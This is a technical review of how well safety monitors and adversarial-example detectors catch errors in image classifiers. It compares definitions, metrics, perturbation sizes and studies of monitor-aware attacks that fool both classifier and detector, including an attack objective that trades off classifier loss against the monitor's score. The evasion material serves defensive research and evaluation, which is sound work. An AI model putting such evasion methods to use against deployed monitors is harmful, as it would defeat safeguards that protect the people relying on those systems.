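The definitions differ most when the classifier resists the attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard correctly labels 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of images attacked with perturbations of size 8/255. On equal numbers of clean and attacked images, a perfect attack detector would flag 79% of the network's errors and miss the rest, which are mistakes on clean images. About three-quarters of its alarms would be for images the network labelled correctly.

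If an attack succeeds on every image, every attack the monitor misses is also an error it misses, so the two definitions of monitor failure agree on attacked images. A high error rate in the classifier therefore makes threat detection a better substitute for error detection, but it doesn't make either easier.

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial images are out-of-distribution data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, list them as a type of such data, alongside unknown classes and changes in image quality. Dario and colleagues, three of whom also worked on that paper, count attacks as a source of errors on in-distribution data. They reserve the term "out-of-distribution monitor" for methods that examine only the input, because an unusual feature or output may come from either the image or the classifier.

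The boundary of the training distribution is unclear for ordinary changes too. In an example from Guérin and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network labelled 93.7% of the original images correctly. As they increased the brightness in three steps, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. We can't tell from these accuracies when an image stops belonging to the training distribution, but anyone with the correct labels can check whether the network is wrong.

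### Does finding unusual images find errors?

Guérin and colleagues tested whether a monitor's performance at threat detection indicates how well it detects errors. They used networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN, a collection of house numbers. For each of these datasets they assembled nine sets of unusual images:

- three sets from other datasets, with classes unknown to the network;
- three sets with altered brightness, blur or pixelation;
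- three sets attacked with FGSM, DeepFool or PGD, at the default settings of an attack library.

With two network designs, DenseNet and ResNet, this gave 54 test cases.

They first simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which flags every unusual image and no ordinary ones. Even for unknown classes, where every answer is wrong by definition, its median detection rate for the network's errors was below 93%. The rate was even lower for altered and attacked images. The detector also flagged many altered or attacked images that the network had labelled correctly.

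This result says little about whether attacked images evade monitors, because the simulated detector found every one of them. All the errors it missed were on ordinary images. With equal numbers of ordinary and unusual images, its detection rate for errors is

a / (a + c),

where a is the network's error rate on the unusual images and c its error rate on the ordinary ones. If c is 5%, the detection rate is 95% for an attack that always succeeds and 86% for one that causes errors on 30% of images. A low rate in this test may therefore simply mean that the attack was weak.

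Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors. Two of them, the Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box, used features. Outside-the-Box raises an alarm when the features lie outside boxes drawn around those of the training images. The other four used the largest softmax probability or the energy, each with and without ReAct, a method that clips unusually high feature values before the last layer.

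The monitors ranked differently under the two definitions. Outside-the-Box had the highest detection rate and was clearly the most cautious monitor in error detection, but not in threat detection. The benefit of ReAct was also easier to see in error detection. A developer who chose a monitor for its ability to recognise unusual images might pick the wrong one for catching errors.

The comparison pools unknown classes, image changes and attacks, so it doesn't show how the monitors rank on attacks alone. It also can't show the effect of ε because it uses one setting per attack. For the five monitors that need a threshold, Guérin and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. Finding this threshold requires labelled examples of the problem, which an engineer preparing for unknown attacks doesn't have.

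Developers usually fit a monitor to all the training images, including those that the classifier gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues removed the misclassified images, since the goal is to detect errors, and this slightly improved a simple version of Outside-the-Box. Its average detection rate for errors rose from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%.

### Safety gain and availability cost

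Detection rates ignore what happens after an alarm. The same research group addressed this in a second paper, *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022). They assign each outcome a value for safety and another for progress with the system's task, and derive three measures:

- Safety gain is the average safety with the monitor minus the average safety without it.
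- Residual hazard is the average safety with a perfect classifier minus the average safety with the actual classifier and its monitor.
- Availability cost is the average progress without the monitor minus the average progress with it.

If all classification errors are equally dangerous and every alarm prevents harm, each measure is a share of all images. Safety gain is the share that are misclassified and trigger an alarm, and residual hazard is the share that are misclassified and trigger no alarm. Availability cost is the share that are classified correctly but trigger an alarm. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the classifier's error rate, and dividing each by that rate gives the monitor's detection rate and miss rate on errors.

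In one experiment, Guerin and colleagues changed the brightness of CIFAR-10 images and compared a monitor that used the classifier's features with one that used an autoencoder's features. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Source of features | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Alarms among errors | Alarms among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 | 57% | 45% |
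| Classifier | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 | 23% | 23% |

The monitor that used the classifier's features raised alarms equally often whether the classifier was right or wrong, so it was no better than chance at finding errors. Its safety gain was still positive, at 0.074, because even random alarms coincide with some errors. Safety gain therefore needs to be read together with availability cost.

Safety gain and residual hazard must add up to the error rate, which also helps to check published results. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) compares five monitors for the same object detector. The sums range from 0.40 to 0.47, although they should be identical if all five monitors were tested on the same images. Differences of a few points between the monitors are therefore hard to interpret.

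Guerin and colleagues found that a monitor that seemed good when scored on individual images performed much worse when scored on the outcomes of whole driving runs. In a driving simulator, a car had to brake for a pedestrian who stepped out from between parked cars. The monitor caught about three-quarters of the pedestrian detector's errors and raised false alarms on only 6.5% of images. But each run had 220 images, so there were about 14 false alarms per run, and a single alarm stopped the car for good. The monitor prevented half of the accidents but reduced the share of time the car was moving by 80 percentage points.

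A false alarm can reduce safety. In a third experiment, a drone had to choose an emergency landing site, and the monitor sometimes rejected the only safe one. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when Guerin and colleagues judged each candidate site separately, but only about a third when they judged the final choice.

### Undetected success

For an attacker, the result that matters is a wrong label without an alarm. Suppose there are N attacked images, the classifier is wrong on E of them, and the monitor is silent on U of those E. Then

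U/N = (E/N) × (U/E),

or in words:

undetected success rate = attack success rate × miss rate among successful attacks.

When every error counts as a success, this is also the residual hazard on attacked images. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* uses the same product under the name "Adversarial Success Rate under Detection". *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) also uses it, because a monitor can detect perturbations that are too strong, which means robust accuracy alone doesn't show an attack's practical impact.

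Multiplying the attack success rate by the monitor's miss rate gives the exact undetected success rate only if the miss rate is measured on successful attacks. Many papers report it for all attacked images, including those the classifier still labels correctly. Suppose the classifier mislabels 900 of 1,000 attacked images and the monitor fails to flag 300 of the 1,000. There are 200 undetected errors if those 300 include all 100 correctly labeled images, and 300 if they include none. The undetected success rate is therefore between 20% and 30%, and the miss rate among successful attacks is between 22% and 33%.

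Multiplying the two reported rates gives 27%, but this assumes that the monitor misses successful and failed attacks equally often. The assumption is plausible for a monitor that measures only the pixel perturbation, since both kinds of attack change the image by about the same amount. It is less plausible for one that uses the classifier's confidence, because a failed attack may leave the correct label with low confidence and trigger an alarm, while a successful one may produce a confident error. The true rate would then be closer to 30%.

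If the classifier's error rate is 90% and the miss rate is unknown, the undetected success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 90%. An AUROC doesn't resolve this uncertainty because it doesn't include the miss rate at the threshold in use. Researchers can avoid the problem by recording, for each attacked image, whether the classifier was wrong and whether the monitor raised an alarm.

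## How detection changes as the perturbation grows

The undetected success rate is the attack success rate multiplied by the miss rate among successful attacks, and both rates depend on the perturbation size, ε. Studies of attacks usually measure only the attack success rate. For example, a 2017 survey by Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli shows a curve of attack success that keeps rising as the permitted perturbation grows. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, object that such a curve leaves out detection. A larger perturbation pushes more images across the boundary between two classes, but it also makes them less like ordinary images, so a monitor is more likely to flag them.

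### Why undetected success can peak

The undetected success rate is the attack success rate, e, multiplied by the monitor's miss rate among successful attacks, m. If m falls as the perturbation size ε grows, undetected success rises only while e grows by a larger factor than m shrinks. For example, if doubling ε raises e from 40% to 60% and lowers m from 50% to 40%, undetected success rises from 20% to 24%. If another doubling raises e to 90% but lowers m to 20%, undetected success drops to 18%. Once the attack fools the classifier on every image, e can't grow, so any further fall in m lowers the undetected success rate.

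Miller and colleagues conclude that attackers need small perturbations even when nobody looks at the images. Biggio and Roli had called this a misconception, because an attacker may prefer to push an image far past the decision boundary, where the classifier is confident in the wrong label. Miller and colleagues reply that this objection assumes a monitor that relies on the classifier's confidence, which they consider a weak design. Their own argument assumes a monitor that responds to the traces an attack leaves.

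*When Not to Classify* (Miller, Wang and Kesidis, 2017) describes an earlier monitor of this kind. It fits probability distributions to the values in several layers of a classifier, separately for each class and using only clean images. An attacked image should be an unusually poor fit for the class the classifier assigns it and an unusually good fit for its original class. The monitor combines these two signs into one score.

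At the weakest of eight settings, the Carlini and Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 fooled the classifier on 31% of images, and the monitor's AUROC was 0.71. Both the attack's success rate and the AUROC tended to rise at stronger settings. A second attack makes large changes to a small number of pixels. On MNIST, the monitor's AUROC was above 0.98 once this attack altered at least 5% of the pixels on average. The attack leaves isolated white dots around the digit, and a program that only counted separate white regions reached an AUROC of 0.97.

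Detection of FGSM attacks showed no clear trend. In that test, Miller and colleagues varied the step size of a gradient search, which they suspect only weakly affects how far past the boundary the image ends up. The lack of a clear trend is therefore poor evidence against the argument.

The 2019 paper also plots the undetected success rate for the Carlini and Wagner attack. The rate peaked at about 13% at an intermediate attack strength.

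### AutoAttack at five sizes

The most detailed figures come from *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, in which Peter Lorenz and colleagues ran AutoAttack at five values of ε. Their classifier, a WideResNet-28-10 without adversarial training, labelled 87% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

The detector applies a Fourier transform and keeps the strength of each wave but not its position. The black-box version transforms the image, while the white-box version transforms the feature maps, the grids of numbers inside the classifier. Here the two terms describe what the detector can access, and the attacker knows nothing about either version. Logistic regression or a random forest then learns to separate clean images from attacked ones.

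The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 for the feature-map version with logistic regression.

| ε | Attack success | Miss rate | Undetected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| 2/255 | 94.4% | 14.0% | 13.2% |
| 1/255 | 56.4% | 30.3% | 17.1% |
| 0.5/255 | 23.1% | 40.7% | 9.4% |

Undetected success was highest at 1/255, where the classifier failed on just over half the images. At 8/255 it failed on all of them, but only one attack in 50 went undetected. Between 0.5/255 and 1/255, attack success grew by a factor of 2.4 while the miss rate fell by a quarter, so undetected success rose. It dropped between 1/255 and 2/255 because attack success grew by a factor of only 1.7 while the miss rate fell by more than half.

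The miss rates appear to cover only successful attacks, which would make the products in the last column exact. Most of the rates are multiples of 1/300, but those on a dataset of faces where few attacks succeeded at 0.5/255 are multiples of 1/117, which suggests that Lorenz and colleagues ran short of successful attacks to test the detector on.

### False alarms change the picture

The rows of the table are comparable only if the false alarm rate is the same in each. Lorenz and colleagues don't give false alarm rates, but they do give F1 scores, from which one can calculate them. If a test contains equal numbers of clean and attacked images, then

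F1 = 2h / (1 + h + f),

where h is the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. At 1/255, h is 69.7% and F1 is 69.3%, so f is about 31%.

The paper doesn't state that it used equal numbers of attacked and clean images, but its results fit that assumption. In one test on ImageNet pictures, a detector caught all 300 attacked images and had an F1 score of 66.67%, which requires 300 false alarms. The simplest explanation is that the test set had 300 attacked and 300 clean images, and the detector flagged all of them.

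The false alarm rates for CIFAR-10 differ greatly from row to row. The last column below estimates the results if the threshold were set to allow 5% false alarms at every ε. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the scores of clean and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width.

| ε | Implied false alarm rate | Undetected success, measured | Undetected success at 5% false alarms, estimated |
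|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 2% | 2.0% | 1% |
| 4/255 | 11% | 7.3% | 15% |
| 2/255 | 20% | 13.2% | 36% |
| 1/255 | 31% | 17.1% | 42% |
| 0.5/255 | 43% | 9.4% | 21% |

Under this assumption the peak stays at 1/255 but more than doubles. If false alarms were limited to 2%, the peak would move to 2/255, at about 52%, compared with 48% at 1/255. The measured peak of 17% depends on a detector that flags almost a third of clean images, a false alarm rate that almost no system could tolerate.

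The small sample also makes the exact position of the peak uncertain. With 300 images, the 95% confidence interval is about 3 points either way for the 17.1% and almost 4 points for the 13.2%, so the two could be equal. The drop from 17.1% to 9.4% is too large to be due to chance.

However, that drop occurs at half a grey level, which is too small to store in an 8-bit file. For an attacker who has to submit such a file, the CIFAR-10 results have no peak, and the smallest perturbation the file can store is the best one.

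### Other datasets

Results for the same detector on other images show that the peak's position depends on how easily the classifier fails. The table gives the undetected success rate. The face classifier sorts celebrity portraits by hair colour.

| Dataset and width in pixels | 8/255 | 4/255 | 2/255 | 1/255 | 0.5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 32 | 2.0% | 9.0% | 15.2% | 18.4% | 15.3% |
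| Faces, 32 | 11.3% | 27.2% | 27.3% | 14.5% | 4.8% |
| Faces, 64 | 2.7% | 10.3% | 28.1% | 32.9% | 12.9% |
| ImageNet, 32 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 3.7% | 12.3% | 18.6% |
| ImageNet, 64 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 12.7% | 36.4% |

For the small face images, undetected success peaks even if the 0.5/255 attack is left out. AutoAttack changed the label of only 28% of them at 1/255, so the attacker did better with 2/255 or 4/255. The ImageNet classifiers are so fragile that AutoAttack still succeeded on more than 90% of images at 0.5/255. Attack success had barely begun to fall at that size, and undetected success was still rising as the perturbation shrank. If undetected success peaks for these classifiers, it does so below half a grey level, which is too small a change to store in an image file.

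Lorenz and colleagues argue from such results that RobustBench's standard test at 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even a simple detector would stop almost all of those attacks. This conclusion doesn't carry over easily to the networks on the leaderboard, which are trained to resist small perturbations, so an attacker may have to use large ones. The study doesn't test whether the detector works as well beside a robust network as beside an ordinary one. If it does, the network would resist small perturbations and the detector would catch large ones.

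### Attacks that stop at the boundary

DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack search for the smallest change that fools the classifier. On CIFAR-10 both succeeded on every image, and the feature-map detector with logistic regression did little better than chance against them. It missed 46% of the DeepFool images and 47% of the Carlini and Wagner images, and the F1 scores imply that it also flagged about 45% of clean images. The same detector missed at most 3% of images attacked with FGSM, the basic iterative method or PGD.

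On CIFAR-100, the detector that examines the image with a random forest missed only 10% of the Carlini and Wagner attacks. This low miss rate is misleading because the detector's F1 score of 64.2% implies a false alarm rate of about 90%.

Small size is the obvious explanation, but the study doesn't report how large these perturbations were. Both attacks also work under the L2 norm and spread their changes differently from AutoAttack, so the study can't separate the effect of size from that of the pattern.

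### Image resolution

At a fixed ε, a larger image contains more altered pixels and so gives a detector more evidence. Lorenz and colleagues found this pattern at ε = 8/255. The random forest that examines the image missed 11% of AutoAttack images made from ImageNet pictures 32 pixels wide, 4.3% at 64 pixels and 0.7% at 128. Its miss rate for PGD fell from 11.7% to 2.7% over the same range. DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack evaded it about half the time at every resolution.

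The detection advantage of high-resolution images doesn't extend to small perturbations. At 1/255, the feature-map detector with logistic regression missed 12.3%, 12.7% and 15% of attacks at the three resolutions. At 0.5/255, it missed 20% at the lowest resolution and 37% at the middle one.

### Training at one size and testing at another

The Fourier detector was trained on the same kind of attack it was tested on, but in practice a defender doesn't know which ε an attacker will choose. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, tested what happens when the training and test attacks differ. They attached a small network to a middle layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier and trained it to distinguish clean images from attacked copies.

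When the detector was trained and tested on the same attack, larger values of ε lowered the classifier's accuracy and made the attack easier to detect. The detector was right on more than 80% of images for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and on more than 90% for every attack that pushed it below 10%. The test contained one clean image for each attacked one, so guessing would have been right half the time. The perturbations were small, and attacks under the L∞ limit changed each pixel value by at most four grey levels.

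Detectors trained at a small ε worked reasonably well at larger ones, but those trained at a large ε worked badly at a small one. This suggests training on the weakest attack that matters, though that can fail too. On pictures from ten ImageNet classes, a detector trained on one weak L2 attack did no better than chance. A detector trained on the same attack with three times the permitted size recognised the weak version with 78% accuracy, so the weak attack did leave traces that the first detector had not learned to detect.

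A detector trained at the usual ε of 8/255 may give almost no protection at 1/255. In that case, a larger share of attacks at small ε would succeed undetected than Lorenz and colleagues measured.

### Detectors that never train on attacks

Other detectors model only clean images and flag whatever departs from them. *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025), a master's thesis from Leiden University, compares four detectors on four datasets at ε from 4/255 to 64/255. Rojas's own detector uses ten small "student" networks trained to reproduce the features that a larger "teacher" network computes from clean images. On an attacked image, the students should copy the teacher badly and disagree with one another, so the detector adds the copying error and the disagreement to get its score.

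Rojas increased the size (ε) of an FGSM attack from 1/255 to 100/255 while keeping its direction fixed. The average detection score rose with ε on all four datasets. On MNIST and the SVHN house numbers, it crossed the alarm threshold at a very small ε, long before the classifier lost much accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it crossed only between 8/255 and 16/255, when the classifier was already making more errors. An attacker on these harder datasets therefore has a range of ε that causes more errors while the average score stays below the threshold, but there is almost no such range on the easier ones.

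Rojas compared the detectors by the area under the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate, counting only false alarm rates up to 20%. This leaves out thresholds that no one would use. A perfect detector scores 0.2 and guessing scores 0.02. The results against FGSM on MNIST were as follows.

| Detector | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student–teacher | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
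| Mahalanobis distance | 0.188 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) | 0.048 | 0.137 | 0.196 |
| ACGAN | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.016 |

The effect of perturbation size is clearest for LID, a monitor that measures how an image's features are spaced among those of its neighbours. As the perturbation grew, LID went from little better than guessing to almost perfect, while the classifier's accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 96.4%.

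ACGAN is an exception to the rule that larger perturbations are easier to detect. It scores images using a network trained both to distinguish real images from generated ones and to classify them. Its detection of PGD attacks was outstanding at small ε but worsened as ε grew. Rojas explains that the score depends on the network's class estimate, which is informative only until the attack disrupts it. Detection improves with perturbation size only if the quantity the monitor measures keeps moving away from its normal values.

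Rojas's tests are fairly good evidence of how detection changes as the perturbation grows. Each test used 10,000 clean and 10,000 attacked images, and he trained every detector five times, except on ImageNet. The detectors' rankings are less certain because he kept the published settings for the competing detectors and did only a limited search for the best settings for his own.

*A Multi-Scale Isolation Forest Approach for Real-Time Detection and Filtering* (Abhulimhen, Begashaw and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trend for video frames attacked with FGSM. The detector found 94.3% of attacks at an ε of 0.01 and 99.8% at 0.2. These numbers deserve little weight. In a sample video the detector flagged 13 of 122 clean frames, a false alarm rate of 11%, but the paper gives the rate as zero because its formula treats clean frames as the ones to be detected. The smallest perturbation tested,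 about two and a half grey levels, was also larger than those at which Lorenz and colleagues found the most undetected errors on CIFAR-10.

### When the attacker knows the monitor

Every peak described so far comes from attacks that ignore the monitor. Miller and colleagues also tried a monitor-aware attack in 2017, which looks for a perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂ + c · ( f(x + δ) + D(x + δ) ).

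The term f is positive while the classifier is still right, and D is positive while the monitor would raise an alarm. Undetected success again peaked once, at about 25%, at an L2 size of about 2.9 and with a false alarm rate of 14%. They take this as a sign that even full knowledge gives the attacker only a modest advantage. But their attack was crude. It changed one pixel value at a time by a fixed step and kept the change if the total fell, so a better search might have found many more undetected successes.

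Later results support that suspicion. Rojas ran PGD with an objective that both raises the classifier's loss and lowers the monitor's score, and tried 12 ways of weighting the two. The maximum ε was 0.1 and the false alarm rate was 10%. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the attack got past both the classifier and the monitor on a very large share of images, against all four detectors he tested. On SVHN, it succeeded about 20% of the time against the student–teacher detector and almost always against the other three. On MNIST, where even tiny perturbations trigger an alarm, it failed against all four.

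Metzen and colleagues had seen the same weakness with perturbations of a single grey level. Their monitor-aware attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 30% and the detector's to almost 50%, which is chance level. Training the detector against such attacks raised its accuracy to above 70%.

Miller and colleagues consider this kind of attacker unrealistic in most settings, because someone who knows the monitor and its threshold would probably need help from an insider. Even an attacker without that knowledge can avoid the drop in undetected success beyond the peak by using less than the full ε. An attacker allowed to change pixels by 8/255 can submit the image made at 1/255, which on CIFAR-10 would raise the undetected success rate from 2.0% to 17.1%. A monitor that responds to size therefore makes part of the allowed range useless to the attacker, but under the best possible strategy,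 undetected success never falls as the limit grows. Rojas likewise observes that the most effective monitor-aware perturbation is usually well inside the limit.

### What people notice

A person looking at the images can also act as a monitor. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people recruited online to judge whether photographs of birds had been altered. Each person saw ten photographs, each 224 pixels wide, in five versions: the original and attacks at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

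Participants almost always missed the smallest perturbations, but they recognised most of the altered images at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255. Since they rarely flagged the faintly altered images, they probably rarely flagged the originals either, so the high rate at 8/255 doesn't come from calling everything altered.

The conditions favoured detection because Redgrave and Czajka told the participants what to look for, showed them examples of clean and altered images beforehand, and presented each photograph several times. Someone who glances at a picture for another purpose would probably notice less. Miller and colleagues point out that in many systems no one looks at the images at all.

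Ordinary classifiers fail at perturbations too small for people to see. In the same paper, AutoAttack reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy on the birds from 73.7% to 0.15% at 1/255, so a human check would have caught almost none of the errors at that size. The most robust network compared, an adversarially trained DenseNet-121, labelled 60.7% of the clean birds correctly, 51.4% at 1/255 and 7.8% at 8/255. AutoAttack thus fooled it on 15% of its originally correct images at 1/255 and on 87% at 8/255, where people spot at least four attacks in five. If people noticed the attacks on this network equally well, fewer than a fifth of those images would become unnoticed errors at either size, compared with nearly all of them for the ResNet-50 at 1/255.

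## Which monitors fail together with the classifier

An attack aimed only at the classifier can also defeat the monitor. If the monitor uses the classifier's confidence, the attack may raise that confidence. If it uses the classifier's features, the attack may move them to where the features of another class normally lie. If the monitor is a separate neural network, the perturbation may fool that network too. The monitor's miss rate depends on ε differently in each case.

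### Confidence returns after the error

The linear digit classifier, which gives the image a score of 2.0, shows what to expect of a confidence monitor. Ignoring clipping, FGSM lowers the score by 15.68 per unit of ε, and the label changes when the score passes zero. A logistic regression gives the class it chooses a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−|s|)), where s is the score. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when this probability is below 80%, meaning the score is between −1.39 and 1.39.

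| ε | Label | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.039 | Right | Silent |
| 0.039 to 0.128 | Right | Alarm |
| 0.128 to 0.216 | Wrong | Alarm |
| Above 0.216 | Wrong | Silent |

The monitor catches the error only while the image is still close to the boundary. If τ is the lowest probability that the monitor accepts and t = ln(τ/(1 − τ)), the error begins at ε = s/Σ|wᵢ| and escapes the monitor from

ε = (s + t)/Σ|wᵢ|.

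To succeed undetected, an attack needs a perturbation t/Σ|wᵢ| larger than it needs to fool the classifier alone. This difference is 0.088 here and is the same for every image that the classifier labels correctly without an attack, so the undetected success curve is the attack success curve shifted right by this amount. Unlike the curves for detectors that respond to the perturbation itself, it has no peak.

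The delay varies from image to image in a deep network, but a confidence monitor should still work better against DeepFool, which stops at the decision boundary, than against PGD.

### Features can land in another class

Suppose a single feature separates two classes. Its average is 0 for one class and 10 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The classifier's boundary is at 5, and the monitor raises an alarm when the squared distance to the nearer average exceeds 9. If an attack moves a typical image from 0 towards 10 by one unit per grey level, the classifier mislabels it from 5 grey levels onwards. The monitor raises an alarm between 3 and 7 grey levels, but not between 7 and 13. It raises an alarm again above 13, where the feature has overshot the second class. The miss rate would therefore first rise with ε and then fall.

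An attack usually moves more than one feature. Suppose a second feature, which has no influence on the label, drifts by half its standard deviation per grey level. At 10 grey levels, the first feature equals the wrong class's average, but the second is 5 standard deviations from its own average. This adds 5² = 25 to the Mahalanobis distance and triggers the alarm. Because of this drift, the monitor detects every error in this example.

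A monitor that uses ordinary distance could miss the same drift. If the second feature's standard deviation is 0.1, a perturbation of 10 grey levels moves it by only 0.5, which adds 0.25 to the squared distance. Whether a feature monitor fails together with the classifier depends on how far the attack moves features that hardly vary in the training data, and whether the monitor gives those features extra weight.

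### Sixteen detectors under four attacks

In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 post-hoc out-of-distribution detectors, which engineers can add to a trained classifier without retraining it. They used images attacked with FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and a masked version of PGD, none of which was designed to evade the detectors.

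For FGSM and PGD, ε was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 on ImageNet. The masked attack changes only a small square of the image, 8 by 8 pixels for the CIFAR datasets and 60 by 60 for ImageNet. It has no limit on ε, so people can see the change. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Classifier | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Masked PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 59.2% | 99.9% | 100% | 68.1% |
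| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 92.0% | 100% | 100% | 88.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 93.3% | 99.97% | 100% | 98.5% |

The next table groups the detectors by what they read and gives the range of AUROCs in each group on CIFAR-10.

| What the detector reads | Number | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Masked PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 6 | 0.66–0.83 | 0.33–0.61 | 0.72–0.87 | 0.62–0.75 |
| Output after adjusting features or weights | 4 | 0.71–0.80 | 0.31–0.45 | 0.73–0.84 | 0.64–0.73 |
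| Other uses of features | 3 | 0.53–0.84 | 0.23–0.57 | 0.61–0.85 | 0.56–0.74 |
| Distance to nearest training features | 1 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.83–0.84 | 0.80–0.86 | 0.70–0.76 |

The output detectors behave as the linear example predicts. The simplest, which uses the largest softmax probability, had an AUROC of 0.87 against DeepFool, 0.81 against FGSM and 0.44 against PGD. FGSM and PGD used the same ε, so the difference in AUROC between them comes from how far each attack pushes an image past the decision boundary.

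With a threshold that flags 5% of clean images, the softmax detector missed 40% of the DeepFool images, 67% of the FGSM images and 99% of the PGD images. If these miss rates cover the same images as the attack success rates, between 26% and 59% of the FGSM images fooled the classifier and went undetected. For PGD, the stronger attack, the share was above 99%.

The results for ImageNet are more extreme. The two Mahalanobis detectors have separate rows because their results differ so much.

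| What the detector reads | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Masked PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 0.70–0.74 | 0.00–0.41 | 0.59–0.65 | 0.11–0.41 |
| Output after adjusting features or weights | 0.66–0.74 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.58–0.63 | 0.07–0.20 |
| Other uses of features | 0.60–0.74 | 0.00–0.05 | 0.55–0.63 | 0.04–0.25 |
| Distance to nearest training features | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Mahalanobis distance, standard | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
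| Mahalanobis distance, relative | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

Thirteen of the 16 detectors did worse than chance against PGD, and nine had an AUROC below 0.01. Those nine detectors scored almost every attacked image as more trustworthy than almost every clean one. A monitor that also flagged unusually confident answers would catch these attacks. But an attack that stopped somewhere between the decision boundary and PGD's end point would leave the confidence at an ordinary level and evade that monitor too.

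DeepFool was harder to detect on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, which the linear example doesn't predict. A likely reason is that the ResNet-50 often has low confidence on clean ImageNet pictures, and mislabels 24% of them, so an image at the decision boundary doesn't stand out.

The Mahalanobis results fit the account of drifting features. On ImageNet, the standard version detected PGD almost perfectly but was close to chance against FGSM at the same ε, so it can't have been responding to the size of the pixel changes. PGD evidently pushed the features into regions where training images have none. The detector based on ordinary distance to the nearest training features was only slightly better than chance against PGD. Lorenz and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the Mahalanobis distance's resilience to its use of covariance, which measures how features vary together.

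Neither version of the Mahalanobis detector is dependable. The relative version, which also accounts for the distance to the training data as a whole, did no better than chance against the masked attack on ImageNet, where the standard version did well. On CIFAR-100, the standard version had an AUROC of 0.84 against PGD but only 0.51 to 0.53 against the other attacks. On CIFAR-10, the standard version missed 48% of the PGD images at a 5% false-alarm rate. Lorenz and colleagues judge all 16 detectors inadequate and credit only the two Mahalanobis versions with partial detection.

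The attacks often changed the heatmaps that show which parts of an image contributed most to the label, but DeepFool left them nearly unchanged for many images. A monitor that checked these heatmaps would therefore probably miss many of the smallest perturbations.

The study uses one ε per dataset, so it compares attacks of different strength but doesn't measure how detection changes with ε. It includes two more classifiers, one for a 200-class version of ImageNet and one with a different design, but their published detection scores are identical in every entry, so at least one set must be a copying error.

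### Three monitors on 79 datasets

An earlier benchmark reached a similarly negative verdict, mostly on images that nobody had attacked. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, placed three monitors beside LeNet, a small convolutional network with about 100,000 parameters:

- ALOOC reads the image. It tries to rebuild the picture as a member of a known class and raises an alarm if the result differs too much from the original.
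- Outside-the-Box reads the features.
- ODIN reads the output, after rescaling the probabilities so that familiar and unfamiliar images are easier to separate.

The 79 datasets cover new classes, noise, sensor failures, changes such as snow and fog, and adversarial attacks using FGSM on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient between the alarms and the truth, which is 1 if every decision is right, 0 if the decisions are no better than chance, and −1 if every decision is wrong.

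| Monitor | CIFAR-10 under FGSM | Traffic signs under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| ALOOC | −0.23 | 0.19 |
| Outside-the-Box | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| ODIN | 0.06 | 0.11 |

All of these values are close to chance, and on CIFAR-10 two monitors were more likely to flag clean images than attacked ones. The results for new classes were little better, at 0.01 to 0.23. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that, across all the datasets, the monitors are no more accurate than a random one, and they found no statistically significant difference between the three. There were exceptions in both directions, such as ALOOC on traffic signs, which reached 0.81 in heavy snow but −0.28 in dense fog.

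The benchmark also lists false alarm rates and miss rates, but the two appear to be swapped. For ODIN on CIFAR-10, the listed miss rate is 81% under FGSM, rotation, snow and fog, while the listed false alarm rate varies between 8% and 32%. False alarms depend only on the clean images, so the constant rate should be the false alarm rate. The correlation coefficient is the same either way, so it is the safer figure to use.

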